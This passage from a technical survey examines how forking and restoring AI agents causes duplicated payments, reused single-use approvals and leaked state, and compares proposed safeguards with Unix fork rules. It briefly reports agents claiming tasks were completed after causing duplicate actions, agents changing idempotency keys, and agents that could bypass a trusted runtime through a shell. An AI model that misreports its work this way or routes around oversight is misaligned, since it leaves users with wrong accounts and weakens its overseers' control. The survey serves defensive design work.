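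That saved key causes a different problem if a user forks the agent to make two separate payments. Both branches have the same key, so the bank may treat the second payment as a repeat and not make it. The harness therefore can't safely copy every key or renew every key. It has to keep the old key for a retry and create a new one for new work.

### Will a model use the same key again?

An agent that still has its first attempt in context usually reuses the same idempotency key when it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 25,930 simulated tasks with faults such as lost replies. When every non-repeatable operation accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of runs with a duplicate operation fell from 28% to 4%.

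In the runs where a request took effect late, agents repeated it with its original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. Another 56 repeats followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of those caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both times the service acted twice.

A careful agent can also check whether its first request went through. In Li's tests the strongest models did this, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when the reply had been lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. Li proves that checking cannot solve this second case unless the agent has a limit on how long a request can take. Until a slow request takes effect, the service's records look the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that will eventually retry after a lost request will therefore also retry after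 a slow enough one, and then both requests take effect.

These agents had an error message to make them cautious, but a restored agent may have no sign that it ever sent a request, so a stronger model will not necessarily do better. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so users can't rely on the agent to report the mistake.

Weaker models can change the key even without a restore. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code to use shopping, mail and other services. Sometimes a block fails after making some of its changes, and the agent rewrites it and runs it again. Of 143 confirmed cases, 30 led to harm that the agents never repaired. Twenty of those duplicated something, four deleted data and six made a new wrong change. Trofimov and Novikov put the rate of harm at about 25% after adjusting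 for how they sampled the cases.

Trofimov and Novikov then replayed 17 cases with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and had it supply an identifier for each operation. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new identifiers. They also cite a study in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Software could instead calculate the key from details of the request, such as the recipient and the amount. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. But it would also have treated changes that the task required as duplicates in 30 cases, most of them harmless. For example, after a shop rejects an order, an agent may have to send an identical request to put the same product in the cart again.

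### An approval that came back

A restore can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to delete a customer's data. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. The employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The restored agent still has the token and doesn't remember using it.

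When the simulated approval service checked only the token's signature, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded. When it also kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two attempts is a small sample, but the result follows from the design because a service that keeps no record cannot tell a first use from a second.

Restoring a server from a snapshot can also undo its record of what has been used. HashiCorp's Vault stores secrets and issues access tokens, and administrators can create tokens that work only once. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's 2024 bug report about a single-use token that had authorised a snapshot of Vault's database. After a restore from that snapshot, the token was back in the database and the user could not revoke it. This is weaker evidence than a case in which Vault accepted a token twice, but it shows that a record of use gives no protection if the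 restore rolls back the record as well.

A test copy of Vault restored from a snapshot may also try to revoke credentials at outside services while the live Vault is still using them. HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* therefore tells administrators to cut the copy off from the network.

### Complaints about 12 frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also searched for reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 agent frameworks and products. They list at least 45 reports. LangGraph had the most (eight or more), followed by OpenClaw (six), and CrewAI and Claude Code (five each). CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

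The reports cover several faults, and not all of them involve a restore. In LiveKit, a toolkit for voice agents, for example, tools ran twice when the software started preparing a reply early. The survey shows that duplicate effects are a common complaint, but it can't show how many came from restores.

### Five ways a restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues tested restores directly. They took 347 tasks from two sets of agent tests, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, and ran each in five systems, for 1,735 runs in all. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and looked for five kinds of failure:

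- **Missing state.** The agent's note that it has checked a settings file comes back, but the file itself returns to an unchecked version.
- **Mismatched state.** The conversation comes from after a successful test, and the code from before the fix that made the test succeed.
- **Changed outside world.** The agent sends a confidential document to everyone on a saved list of employees, one of whom has since left.
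- **Different replay.** The agent repeats a random selection of tests, misses the fault that the first selection found, and releases the software.
- **Forgotten effect.** The agent requests a new access key, forgets it in the restore and requests another. The forgotten key stays active.

The table gives the percentage of each system's 347 runs in which the failure occurred.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All five |
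|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Mismatched state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Different replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
| Forgotten effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

E2B had no missing or mismatched state because it saves the sandbox's files and memory together. Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them without the matching conversation. Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few of the test tasks did anything lasting outside the sandbox, so the 2% is weak evidence about agents that make payments.

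The high rates should be interpreted with some care because Wu and colleagues used a broad definition, counting any difference that could change the task's outcome as relevant to security. An agent that fixes a bug differently after being restored could count as a failure even if nobody is harmed. The researchers did turn 30 of the confirmed failures into working attacks, but they assumed that the agent had loaded malicious instructions.

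They also built three complete demonstrations with a hostile service or hostile instructions. In Hermes, the agent released a program containing malware because a clean version had passed the security check. In Cline, a forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox ended up on a real one. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments.

The LangGraph case raises the question of when an agent should record a payment. An agent that pays first may pay again if it crashes before recording the payment, while one that records first may never pay if it crashes in between. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between the two steps. Acting first failed in 90 of them and recording first in 93. Changing the order therefore does not solve the problem, though the figures don't measure how often such crashes happen, because the researchers placed every crash at the worst moment.

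### What resuming should guarantee

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six requirements for software that pauses and resumes agents, and tests five frameworks against them. Most of the tests used fixed code without a language model, so any duplicates in those tests came from the framework. A dash means Khan did not test the requirement.

| Requirement | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | CrewAI | pydantic-graph | AutoGen |
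|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last recorded step | Met | Depends on method | Not met | Met | – |
| Cause each external effect at most once per branch | Met after a pause, not after a crash | Depends on method | Not met | Met | Met |
| Give each fork the answer supplied for it | Not met | Met | – | – | – |
| Refuse to save invalid state | Not met | Met | – | Met | Met, when loading |
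| Use each approval at most once | Met in sequence, not with simultaneous requests | Met | – | Met | Met in a simpler test |
| Make the same recovery decision from the same records | Met | – | – | – | – |

One of LlamaIndex's two methods repeats earlier steps, as its documentation warns. pydantic-graph met every requirement Khan tested, but it could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

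According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore will not repeat completed work. When Khan tested this with Flows, CrewAI's system for event-driven tasks, a completed step ran again. CrewAI had rebuilt its data from the starting values, so its final total was correct, and the repeat showed up only in a count kept outside CrewAI. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while CrewAI's records looked right.

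When Khan resumed a LangGraph agent twice from the same approval request, first with "yes" and then with "no", LangGraph used "yes" both times. The same fault appeared in all 80 runs with two Claude models. In one of these tests, a person changed the approved value before the second resume, but the tool ran again with the old value.

LangGraph could also use one approval many times if several processes resumed the agent at once. With 16 processes, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials. LangGraph does not record the approval as used until the approved step has finished, so any process that resumes the agent during that step can use the approval again. If the step waits five seconds for a payment service, other processes have about five seconds to pay again. When Khan added a check that claimed the approval in the shared database before the step began, only one process went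 ahead.

Khan also proves that a framework can't reliably distinguish a retry from a fork when an answer is repeated, unless the request includes something that marks it as a fork. Suppose a user has approved a payment, the agent has paid, and the same "yes" arrives again. The framework should do nothing if the network delivered the message twice, but the agent should pay again in a new branch if the user wants one. When the two messages are identical, any fixed response is wrong in one of these cases, and random guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

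Even with such a mark, Khan's requirements allow one payment in each branch the user requests. A user who wants two branches but only one payment also needs the bank's help, and both branches must send the same idempotency key.

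## Proposed rules for forking an agent safely

Khan's requirements do not specify which permissions and unfinished requests a copied agent should receive. Three research designs from 2026 propose rules for this. Agent libOS limits what the copy may do, ACRFence handles requests that a restored agent repeats, and an exact checker determines whether a fork is allowed.

### Agent libOS: permissions checked again at the fork

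*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that treats each agent as a process with its own ID, permissions and budget. An agent can gain tools and instructions as it works, but a new tool brings no new permissions. Each permission is a record in the runtime's database that lists its holder, what it covers and any limit on its use. Copying the agent's context therefore doesn't copy its permissions, and the runtime has to select which ones to issue again at a fork.

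Suppose the data-cleaning agent saves a checkpoint at noon. It may read and write the customer table, it has permission to delete one backup, and its request to email a report is still waiting. At 1 pm an administrator revokes its write access. At 2 pm a user forks the agent from the noon checkpoint, and the runtime applies five rules:

- The copy gets a new process ID. Permissions, budgets and log entries all belong to an ID, so the log shows which of the two agents did what.
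- The runtime discards the waiting email request. The original may have sent the email since noon, and the copy would send it again, much as a thread copied by forkall repeats its unfinished work.
- The runtime checks the saved permissions against those the original has now, so the copy gets no write access. Otherwise anyone could undo a revocation by forking from an older checkpoint.
- The copy gets no expired permissions and none with a limited number of uses. If it received the permission to delete one backup, the two agents could delete two.
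- The copy's budget comes out of its parent's. With a full budget for each copy, an agent allowed 100,000 tokens could fork nine times and use a million.

The copy keeps its read access. If it needs to delete the backup, someone has to give it a new permission.

These rules do not prevent every repeated action. The copy may still try to email the report, and the runtime will allow it if the copy has lasting permission to send email. Agent libOS has a stricter rule for crashes. It records each external action before attempting it, and if a crash leaves the outcome unknown, it does not retry the action until it has evidence of what happened. This avoids making a payment twice, for example, but the work may stop until someone checks.

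Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, in which no language model chose the actions. The agents completed all 33, and none of the 119 effects they caused was unauthorised. When Zhang turned off the rule that narrows permissions at a fork, one of 120 effects was unauthorised. The rule mattered in that case, but one effect is weak evidence of how well it works in general. Zhang did not run similar tests with the rules on waiting requests and budgets turned off. Another 12 runs with a real model had no safety failures, but they tested restarts rather than forks.

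### ACRFence: return the old answer or declare a fork

ACRFence is meant to catch repeats like the second email. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call, including the details of the request and the branch it came from. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. What happens next depends on its verdict:

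- The call is equivalent to an earlier one. If the agent asks to send Bob 500 dollars again under a new reference number, ACRFence returns the bank's recorded answer and sends nothing to the bank.
- The call is different. If the agent now wants to pay Carol, ACRFence blocks the request, shows the agent the earlier payment and requires an explicit fork with a new branch ID.
- The call would reuse a spent credential. If the agent is about to use the manager's single-use approval again, ACRFence warns it before the call goes out.

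To judge equivalence, the model has to separate details that express what the user wants, such as the amount and the recipient, from details that vary between runs, such as reference numbers and times. A model can do this for a new tool without labels, whereas with fixed rules a developer would have to label the details by hand for every tool.

But the same kind of detail can belong to either group. If Bob sends two 500-dollar invoices, only the invoice number distinguishes a new payment from a repeat. A model that ignores the number will return the first receipt, and the agent will report the second invoice as paid. Conversely, a restored agent might repeat a 500-dollar payment as two of 250 dollars, neither of which matches the log. ACRFence would then prompt for a fork, and an agent that declared one could pay Bob twice. Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether the agent itself may declare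 a fork.

The warning that a credential has already been used helps an agent that has forgotten using it. It would not necessarily stop an employee who restored the agent in order to misuse the approval, so the approval service still needs its own record of used tokens.

ACRFence is still only a proposal. The model may misclassify calls, either by accident or because an attacker tricks it, and Zheng and colleagues leave both problems for later work.

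### One laptop, two suppliers

Yusheng Zheng, who led the ACRFence paper, also led the work on the exact checker, published in August 2026. This design replaces the model's judgement with a calculation. Zheng and colleagues assume a trusted runtime that stores the task's possible steps and keeps a record the agent cannot change. Before a fork, restore or merge, the checker uses the record to calculate whether the task can still finish within the rules.

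In the paper's main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint and gets the school's approval for one purchase. It then asks to fork into two alternatives, one buying from supplier L and the other from supplier R. The school's policy allows payment only after approval and to only one supplier, and shipment only after payment.

The runtime distinguishes a call, which is a step in the task, from the action it refers to. Several calls can refer to one action, and they then share one authorisation record:

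| Calls | Action | Authorisation record |
|---|---|---|
| The approval request and its copy after a restore | Approve one purchase | Shared |
| Payment in the L branch | Pay L | Its own |
| Payment in the R branch | Pay R | Its own |
| Shipment in either branch | Ship the one order | Shared |

If the agent returns to the checkpoint, the approval is missing from its context, so it asks for approval again. The runtime matches the copied call to an action it has already authorised and returns the school's earlier answer without asking the school again.

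Agent libOS would leave a one-time approval with the original agent, just as fork leaves a process-owned lock with the parent process. Under the rule proposed here, the copies share the approval, as processes share a lock owned by an open file description.

At the fork, the log already contains the budget and the approval, so each branch needs only a payment and then a shipment. The policy allows both sequences, and the checker accepts the fork. The first call in either branch then disables the other, so a payment to L disables the R branch. BranchFS instead lets the branches keep running until one commits.

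If the policy ruled out supplier R, the checker would refuse the whole fork, even though the policy would allow buying from L. The agent asked for a choice between two suppliers, and leaving one out would change what the fork means.

The checker also stops an agent from dropping R from the task later unless the purchase from R has finished or the school has approved the removal. If the agent dropped R before then, every remaining step would obey the policy, but the school would have lost an option it still required. Without this rule, an untrusted agent could get a plan accepted by leaving out any requirement that blocked it.

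The agent also cannot pay R, restore the checkpoint and then buy from L. The payment to R carries over along with the approval, and the policy forbids a second payment.

### Two safe plans that cannot stay open together

The checker begins with $B_0$, the set of all ways to finish the task that obey the policy. Each member is a pair $(o, y)$, where $o$ is a result, such as buying from L, and $y$ is a sequence of calls that achieves it. The checker then removes any sequence that would cut off another result along the way. If $B$ is the set that remains after one round, the next round keeps

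$$\Phi(B) = \{(o,y) \in B_0 : \forall z \preceq y,\ \forall o' \in \text{Compat}(z),\ \exists (o',y') \in B \text{ with } z \preceq y'\}$$

$z \preceq y$ means that $z$ is a prefix of $y$, possibly empty. $\text{Compat}(z)$ contains every result that could begin with $z$ if the policy is ignored. After each step of a permitted sequence, every result that still looks possible must have a permitted way to finish. The checker repeats this check until the set stops changing, and accepts the fork if the set is not empty.

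Zheng and colleagues show why this matters with a software release that must support two plans. In the normal plan, the agent gets approval and then deploys the software. In an emergency, it deploys first and then files a report. The policy permits both sequences, and both plans use the same deployment call. The checker works as follows:

1. It starts with two sequences, approve–deploy and deploy–report.
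2. It considers what happens if the agent deploys first. The normal plan also includes deployment, so it still looks possible, but it could now finish only as deploy–approve, which the policy forbids. The checker removes deploy–report.
3. The emergency plan now has no permitted sequence, even before the first call. The checker therefore removes approve–deploy as well.
4. Nothing remains, so the checker refuses.

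Each plan is safe by itself, but the runtime has no good response when the agent asks to deploy first. If it allows the call, the normal plan can no longer finish, and if it blocks the call, the emergency plan is impossible.

The shared deployment call does not show which plan the agent is following. Under the paper's definitions, giving each plan its own deployment call would solve this problem, because an emergency deployment would then rule out the normal plan. The laptop fork passes for the same reason, since its first call is a payment to a particular supplier.

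When the checker refuses, it returns a proof that lists the sequences it removed, in order, with the reason for each. Another program can verify this proof. An acceptance is valid only for the record the checker examined, so if any call goes through before the new rules take effect, the runtime has to check again.

### Why a log of calls and approvals is not enough

Zheng and colleagues prove that a checker needs four kinds of information to always be right: the task's structure and required results, which calls refer to the same action, earlier authorisations and progress, and which version of the rules is in force. For each kind, they construct two records that look identical without that information but require opposite answers.

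They give another pair for the links between past authorisations and actions. For example, the policy might allow one approval in total, when the log contains one and a restored branch includes a call to approve purchase 42.

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| The past approval was for | Purchase 42 | Purchase 43 |
| The restored call | Reuses that approval | Needs a second approval |
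| Correct answer | Accept | Refuse |

Both records contain the same calls, the same two possible actions and one approval. Without the links, the checker cannot distinguish them, so any result it returns will be wrong for one of them.

This result also limits ACRFence, whose model has to infer the links from the request and its context. If neither shows which of Bob's invoices a payment is for, a better model won't help. But the theorem is about checkers that never make mistakes, and a model could still be right most of the time.

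The exact checker needs someone to supply the links in advance. When a request arrives, the runtime converts it to a standard form and looks for a registered action that matches. If the standard form leaves out the invoice number, the runtime treats two invoices as one action, just as a model would if it overlooked the number. The advantage is that people can inspect and correct the standard form before the agent starts.

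### What the proofs cover

Zheng and colleagues proved the core of the design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For tasks with finitely many calls in fixed sequences, they proved that the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists. The proofs cover two forms each of fork, restore and merge. They also show that a tool call made during a rule change falls entirely before or entirely after it, and that later calls keep the task safe.

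Other results have only written proofs. These include the theorem about the four kinds of information, the extension to tasks whose calls can happen in several orders, and the result that the full runtime behaves like an ideal one.

All of this rests on assumptions about the runtime and the services it uses:

- Every tool call passes through the trusted runtime.
- The agent cannot alter the record, the policy or the links.
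- Each change to the record happens completely or not at all, even if the machine crashes.
- Outside services can recognise repeated requests or report what they have done.

The first assumption is hard to meet when an agent can run its own code. An agent with a shell and a saved bank login may be able to pay a supplier without the request passing through the runtime.

The runtime also needs a finite description of the task. It rejects a workflow in which the agent may call a tool any number of times before finishing, although it can register further steps later. This requirement suits a purchasing procedure better than open-ended research or debugging.

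The program passed 19 tests. For tasks with 2 to 128 possible results, it took 0.1 to 53 milliseconds to accept a change. Listing the 720 possible orders of six independent calls took about 50 milliseconds, but ten such calls would have more than 3.6 million orders. The tests covered the checker and small examples of each type of change, but not a language model at work or the complete procedure for switching rules.

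### The three designs compared

| | Agent libOS | ACRFence | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | The runtime, in its database | A program between the agent and its tools | A trusted runtime that the agent cannot alter |
| What the copy may not inherit | Waiting requests, a separate full budget, and revoked, expired or limited-use permissions | The ability to repeat an irreversible action unnoticed | A fresh chance to authorise a past action, or access tokens issued under the old rules |
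| How it recognises a repeated action | The fork rules do not address this | A model's judgement | Registered links between calls and actions |
| Untested in deployment | Forks by agents doing real work | The whole design | The complete runtime, with a real agent and real services |

The designs could be combined, since they address different problems. An agent might fork under Agent libOS's permission rules while a shared authorisation record prevented a duplicate payment. Nobody has yet tested such a combination.

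All three would also fail if a restore rolled back their own record, as happened with Vault's single-use token.

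## Which inheritance rules carry over to agents

Two papers directly compare agents with Unix processes. Ke built agents as processes, with the PID as the agent's identity and the exit status as its report to its parent. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They found that 11 work in much the same way and 65 are missing. They rate fork and exec as "degraded", meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check the agent can get around.

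That map covers what agents have now. It leaves open which POSIX rules a copied agent ought to follow.

### An agent forked at noon

Suppose an agent works for an online shop, and a customer, Dana, has complained about a broken dishwasher. At noon the agent has:

- a context of 80,000 tokens, including the whole correspondence;
- ticket 318 in the shop's queue, which it has claimed so that no other agent works on it;
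- an open session with the orders database;
- a manager's approval for one refund of 400 dollars, not yet used;
- a reminder set for 3 pm to check with the courier;
- two helper agents, one looking for the invoice and one comparing replacement models;
- a promise to give Dana an answer by 5 pm.

A user now forks the agent. The original, A, continues to work towards a refund, while the copy, B, prepares to offer a replacement.

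| Item | Unix counterpart | What the Unix rule does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Private memory | Gives each process its own copy | Carries over with changes |
| Database session | Open file description | Has both processes share it | Fails |
| Random seed, reference numbers | Private memory | Copies them unchanged | Fails |
| Claimed ticket | Process-owned lock | Leaves it with the parent | Carries over |
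| Unused approval | Private memory, or a lock | Copies the memory; leaves the lock with the parent | Memory rule fails; lock rule carries over with changes |
| Reminder | Timer | Leaves it with the parent | Carries over |
| Request awaiting a reply | Asynchronous input or output | Leaves it with the parent | Carries over with changes |
| Helpers | Threads or child processes | Leaves them with the parent | Carries over |
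| Identity | PID and fork's return value | Gives the child a new PID and each process a different value | Carries over with changes |
| Promise to Dana | None | – | No rule to carry over |

The verdicts concern what B should get, regardless of who enforces it. They are inferences from the POSIX rules and from how earlier copies failed, except where a named author draws the comparison.

### What the copy gets

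Separate contexts work as well for agents as separate memory does for processes. What B reads after noon doesn't affect A. But an agent's context also contains statements about the agent itself, and the fork makes some of them false in the copy. B inherits the statement "I have claimed ticket 318", which is true only of A, so the harness has to add corrections to B's context.

A full copy also inherits the original's mistakes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when a user wants work checked, Claude may give the task to a copy of the conversation that produced the work. If A misread the warranty date at 11 am, B starts with the same misreading, so B's agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. A reviewer should start with a fresh context, as a process does after exec.

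Under the Unix rule for open connections, A and B would send commands over the same database session, which is how forked web workers garbled theirs. B should instead open a new connection, as library developers recommend for forked processes. Even then, B's context may not match what the new session shows. Suppose A changed Dana's address at 11:58 inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes final only when A commits them. B's context describes the address as changed, but the new session will normally show the old one until A commits. B should therefore reread any record it relies on.

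Unix programs generated duplicate secrets because fork copied their random-number state, so B needs new seeds unless the user wants both agents to make the same random draws. If A has already chosen a reference number for the refund, A keeps it for retries, and B must not use it for a payment of its own.

Copies can also undermine rules that require several agents to agree. Brooker and colleagues liken clones that keep one identity to a Sybil attack, in which one party takes part in a system as if it were several. If the shop required two agents to agree on any refund above 300 dollars, A and B could satisfy the rule with only one opinion between them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem. When a modified agent needs independent approval, the paper's design does not count approvers that have the same controller as the agent.

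### What the original keeps

If A keeps ticket 318, B is allowed to prepare an offer but not to close the case. The kernel can enforce this rule for file locks because it records which process owns each lock. A ticket queue may identify the claimant only by an account name or a claim number, and B has copies of both, so the queue may be unable to distinguish B from A.

*Claim Plane* (2026), a system for coding agents that work in parallel, lets only one agent at a time claim a working directory and write to it. Each new claim gets a higher number than the last, so a service can refuse requests that carry an old number. If agent A holds claim 41 and agent B takes over, B gets 42, and a late request from A fails. But if a fork copies number 41 to both agents, their requests look the same. The harness should therefore keep the number outside the context and attach it only to A's requests.

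The approval raises the same problem. If it is a token in the context, fork copies it, and a service that keeps no record of used tokens could refund Dana's 400 dollars twice. Agent libOS would leave the approval with A, while the exact checker would let both agents refer to one shared record. Which is right depends on what the manager approved. If the manager agreed that Dana should get 400 dollars back, either agent could issue the refund, as long as only one does. If the manager approved A's plan, the approval belongs with A. The lock rules need one change, because a process can release a lock and take it again, but an approval can be used only once.

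Under the POSIX rule for timers, only A will check with the courier at 3 pm. But B's context still mentions the reminder, so without a correction B may wait for it or set another.

Requests in progress need a stricter rule than POSIX's. Suppose that just before noon A asked the courier's system to collect the dishwasher, and no reply has arrived. POSIX would leave the operation with A, but B's context ends with an unanswered request, which the model may send again. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, would refuse to let a copy continue from such a point, because the request may have succeeded without the log showing it. Once the reply is in the log, the fork can go ahead, and B must use the recorded reply without repeating the request.

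Nakajima checked every possible fork point in 5,540 logs from one agent system. Of the 317,296 points, 36,251 (about 11%) fell between a request to the model and its reply, so a harness that forks at arbitrary moments would hit this problem regularly. None of the 121 actual forks in the logs had copied an outside request, so there is less evidence about what happens afterwards. Nakajima tested that case only with one offline example.

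The two helpers have their own contexts, so they resemble child processes more than threads. B cannot collect their results in either case, because a forked process has no access to its parent's other threads and cannot wait on its parent's existing children. If the fork copied the helpers, the shop would pay for two invoice searches. If it doesn't, B may wait for reports that will go only to A, much as a forked child waits for a mutex that no thread will unlock. The harness should tell B not to expect those reports, and B can start its own helpers.

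### Telling each agent which one it is

Wang and Zheng propose a `branch()` call that returns 0 to the parent and 1, 2 and 3 to the children. This suits agents that try several approaches, because each child can use its number to choose one. Unix `fork()` returns 0 to every child, so the children need another way to tell themselves apart.

A Unix fork call can either produce a child or refuse. Nakajima proposes a fork call with a third possible outcome, producing a child that must meet a condition, such as using a recorded reply.

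An agent needs the answer as text. The harness could end B's context with a notice such as this: "You are B, copied from A at noon. A keeps ticket 318, the helpers, the reminder and the promise to Dana. Prepare a replacement offer, but do not send it." In a Unix program, the processor follows the code a programmer wrote to act on the return value, but a model can misread or ignore the notice. Li and colleagues would class a rule as degraded if it exists only in the prompt, so B's permissions should also prevent it from closing the ticket or sending the offer.

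### Secrets and intentions in the text

The kernel can wipe a marked page of memory in a forked child, but a secret in an agent's context can spread beyond the text where it first appeared. If a tool result contains the database password, the model may later write that the password is last year's with a 7 at the end. Deleting the tool result would leave that hint in the context.

The best solution is to keep secrets out of the context, as Anthropic's vault does for many tools. If a password is already in the text, the shop can change it and give the new one only to the agent that needs it. The harness could also start B with an empty context and a short handover note. This discards everything the note omits, as exec discards a process's memory, including most of the inherited context that made forking B useful.

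Intentions are harder to find than passwords. If the agent wrote at 11:50, "I will send Dana the courier's report," both A and B can take this as their own plan. The duplicated output buffer was a simple version of the same fault. Programmers avoided it by emptying the buffer before the fork or having the child discard it.

A harness could use both remedies. Before the fork, it would let the agent finish small tasks and list the rest. Afterwards, it would assign each listed task to A or B and tell the other agent to drop it. The agent might leave a task off the list, so the email tool should also check which agent holds the ticket.

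An agent that goes back to an earlier state may need its files as they were then, but also its memory of what went wrong afterward, which the saved text doesn't contain. Ke calls this "rollback without amnesia" and names it as a limit of the process model, in which time only moves forward. The rules for Unix fork don't cover this case, because fork never takes a process back to an earlier state.

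### No kernel over all the services

The Unix kernel can enforce its rules because processes can get files, timers and new processes only through it. No single system controls access to the shop's database, its ticket queue, the courier and the email provider in this way. If B has the database password, it can open a session regardless of the harness's rules.

Unix has the same limit, though, for anything held by an outside service, where it has always relied mostly on convention. For example, the kernel never stopped forked programs from mixing their commands on a database connection, so library developers had to find their own remedies.

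Each service can still enforce the rule for its own records. The queue can allow one claim per ticket, the approval service can reject a used token, and a payment service can detect a repeated reference number. But the services cannot keep their records consistent with each other by working separately. If B's replacement goes ahead, for example, nothing in the approval service's records would cause it to cancel A's refund.

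Zheng and colleagues propose filling this gap with a runtime that checks every call against one record, and Zhu and Wang propose a similar gateway. Both designs work only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

### Copies without a parent

Many POSIX rules leave something with the parent, but some agent forks have no surviving parent. In Zhu and Wang's design, the original stops and two or more successors start in the same step. Agents started from an old snapshot, or for several attempts at one training task, are also siblings.

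Zhu and Wang's answer is to divide what the original had. A right that only one agent may hold goes to one successor at most, and the successors' budgets must fit within what the original had left. Otherwise two successors of an agent with a limit of 100 units could together spend 200, although each would pass a check on its own. As Zhu and Wang put it, "Forking creates principals, not authority." (A principal is a party that can hold permissions.)

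Dividing permissions among successors can still let them do together what nobody authorised. If one may read private records and another may email outsiders, the two could leak data. Zhu and Wang therefore check the complete action, including the data and its destination, against a single grant.

If the shop replaced the noon agent with two successors, it would have to choose which one got the ticket, the reminder and the promise. The rules in the table can then apply, with the chosen successor in the parent's place.

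The same choice arises if both agents run until 2 pm and the user then keeps B and stops A. Unix is a poor model for this handover because the kernel releases a process-owned lock when its owner ends, and any waiting process may take it before the child does. Zhu and Wang stop the old agent and activate the new one in a single step, so that a crash cannot leave both active. The ticket and the reminder should move in the same step.

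### The promise to Dana

A promise entitles its recipient to demand that the promisor keep it and to release the promisor from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) takes this account from philosophy and applies it to agents. POSIX gives no outsider a comparable claim on a process.

The closest Unix precedent for leaving a duty with one process after a fork may be the semaphore adjustment. A process that takes one unit from a semaphore can have the kernel return it when the process ends. POSIX clears this pending return in a forked child, so the kernel returns the unit only once. The precedent is weak because the kernel does the work itself and nobody can waive the duty.

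*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses promise theory, in which no agent may promise anything on another's behalf. If B counts as another agent, A's promise does not bind B. But B has the same history as the agent that made the promise, so whether B counts as another agent is the point in dispute.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, describe an arrangement in which a copy inherits the original's standing commitment but not its money. A task given to the family of copies creates one duty that they all share. Whichever copy does the work gets paid, and the duty ends for the rest. Gurney and Morstatter simulated this with 16 providers, 16 copies and 64 tasks. Every task succeeded, so the simulation can't show what happens when each copy leaves the work to another.

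Dana wants one answer by 5 pm. She may get none if the promise binds only A and A crashes at 4 pm, or two conflicting answers if it binds both A and B. A reasonable compromise is to record the promise on ticket 318 and make whoever holds the ticket responsible for it. If A crashes, the shop can reassign the ticket and the promise together. The record also helps if Dana tells A at 2 pm that she no longer needs an answer, because B's context would still contain the promise.

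Whichever agent takes over the promise also needs a reminder. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise later actions without the means to perform them, for instance because they cannot act again until the user writes. B could be in that position at 5 pm if nothing is scheduled to start it.

### Who answers for a copy's acts

Suppose B ignores its instructions at 12:30 and offers Dana a model the shop doesn't sell. If A and B were Unix processes, the system would have several records that might help establish who was responsible.

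B's parent PID would identify A, because The Open Group's rule sets it to the PID of the process that called fork. If A ends first, the kernel gives B a new parent, often process 1 (init), and the process table no longer shows that B came from A.

B would also have A's user ID, which the kernel uses to determine what a process may do. The ID identifies the account behind B's permissions, but if ten employees and several agents use that account, it does not identify which of them made the decision.

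When B finished, the kernel would keep B's exit status, a number from 0 to 255 where 0 means success, until B's parent collected it. B's program sets this number when it ends normally, so B could report success after making the wrong offer. The kernel can independently determine only that the process ended and whether a signal killed it.

None of this makes A answerable for B. A can end without collecting B's status, and B can then carry on under its new parent. The Linux man-pages describe a setting that signals a process when its parent ends, but fork turns that setting off in the child. Unix lets an administrator trace a running process to the account it uses, but the people who run the system have to decide who is to blame.

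Current agents often have weaker records than Unix processes do. According to Li and colleagues, an agent has no user identity of its own and acts as the person who runs it. They tested three coding agents, and in all 45 runs a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could. An agent's own declaration that it is done serves as its exit status. In Claude Code, a command to stop a task reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running under init.

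*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal side of this gap. An agent can create persistent copies that do their own work without anyone registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. The responsible person is liable, and so has to supervise every copy.

A permanent record of each agent's ancestry would improve on the parent PID. Zhu and Wang give each new agent a fresh identity and record its complete line of descent, so withdrawing an ancestor's rights also applies to descendants that start later. *L3M* (2026) goes further and retires all of an agent's descendants along with it. That prevents orphans, but the shop could then no longer stop A and keep B. The record should also name whoever requested the fork. The user requested the noon fork, so a record that linked B only to A would point to an agent that had no part in the decision.

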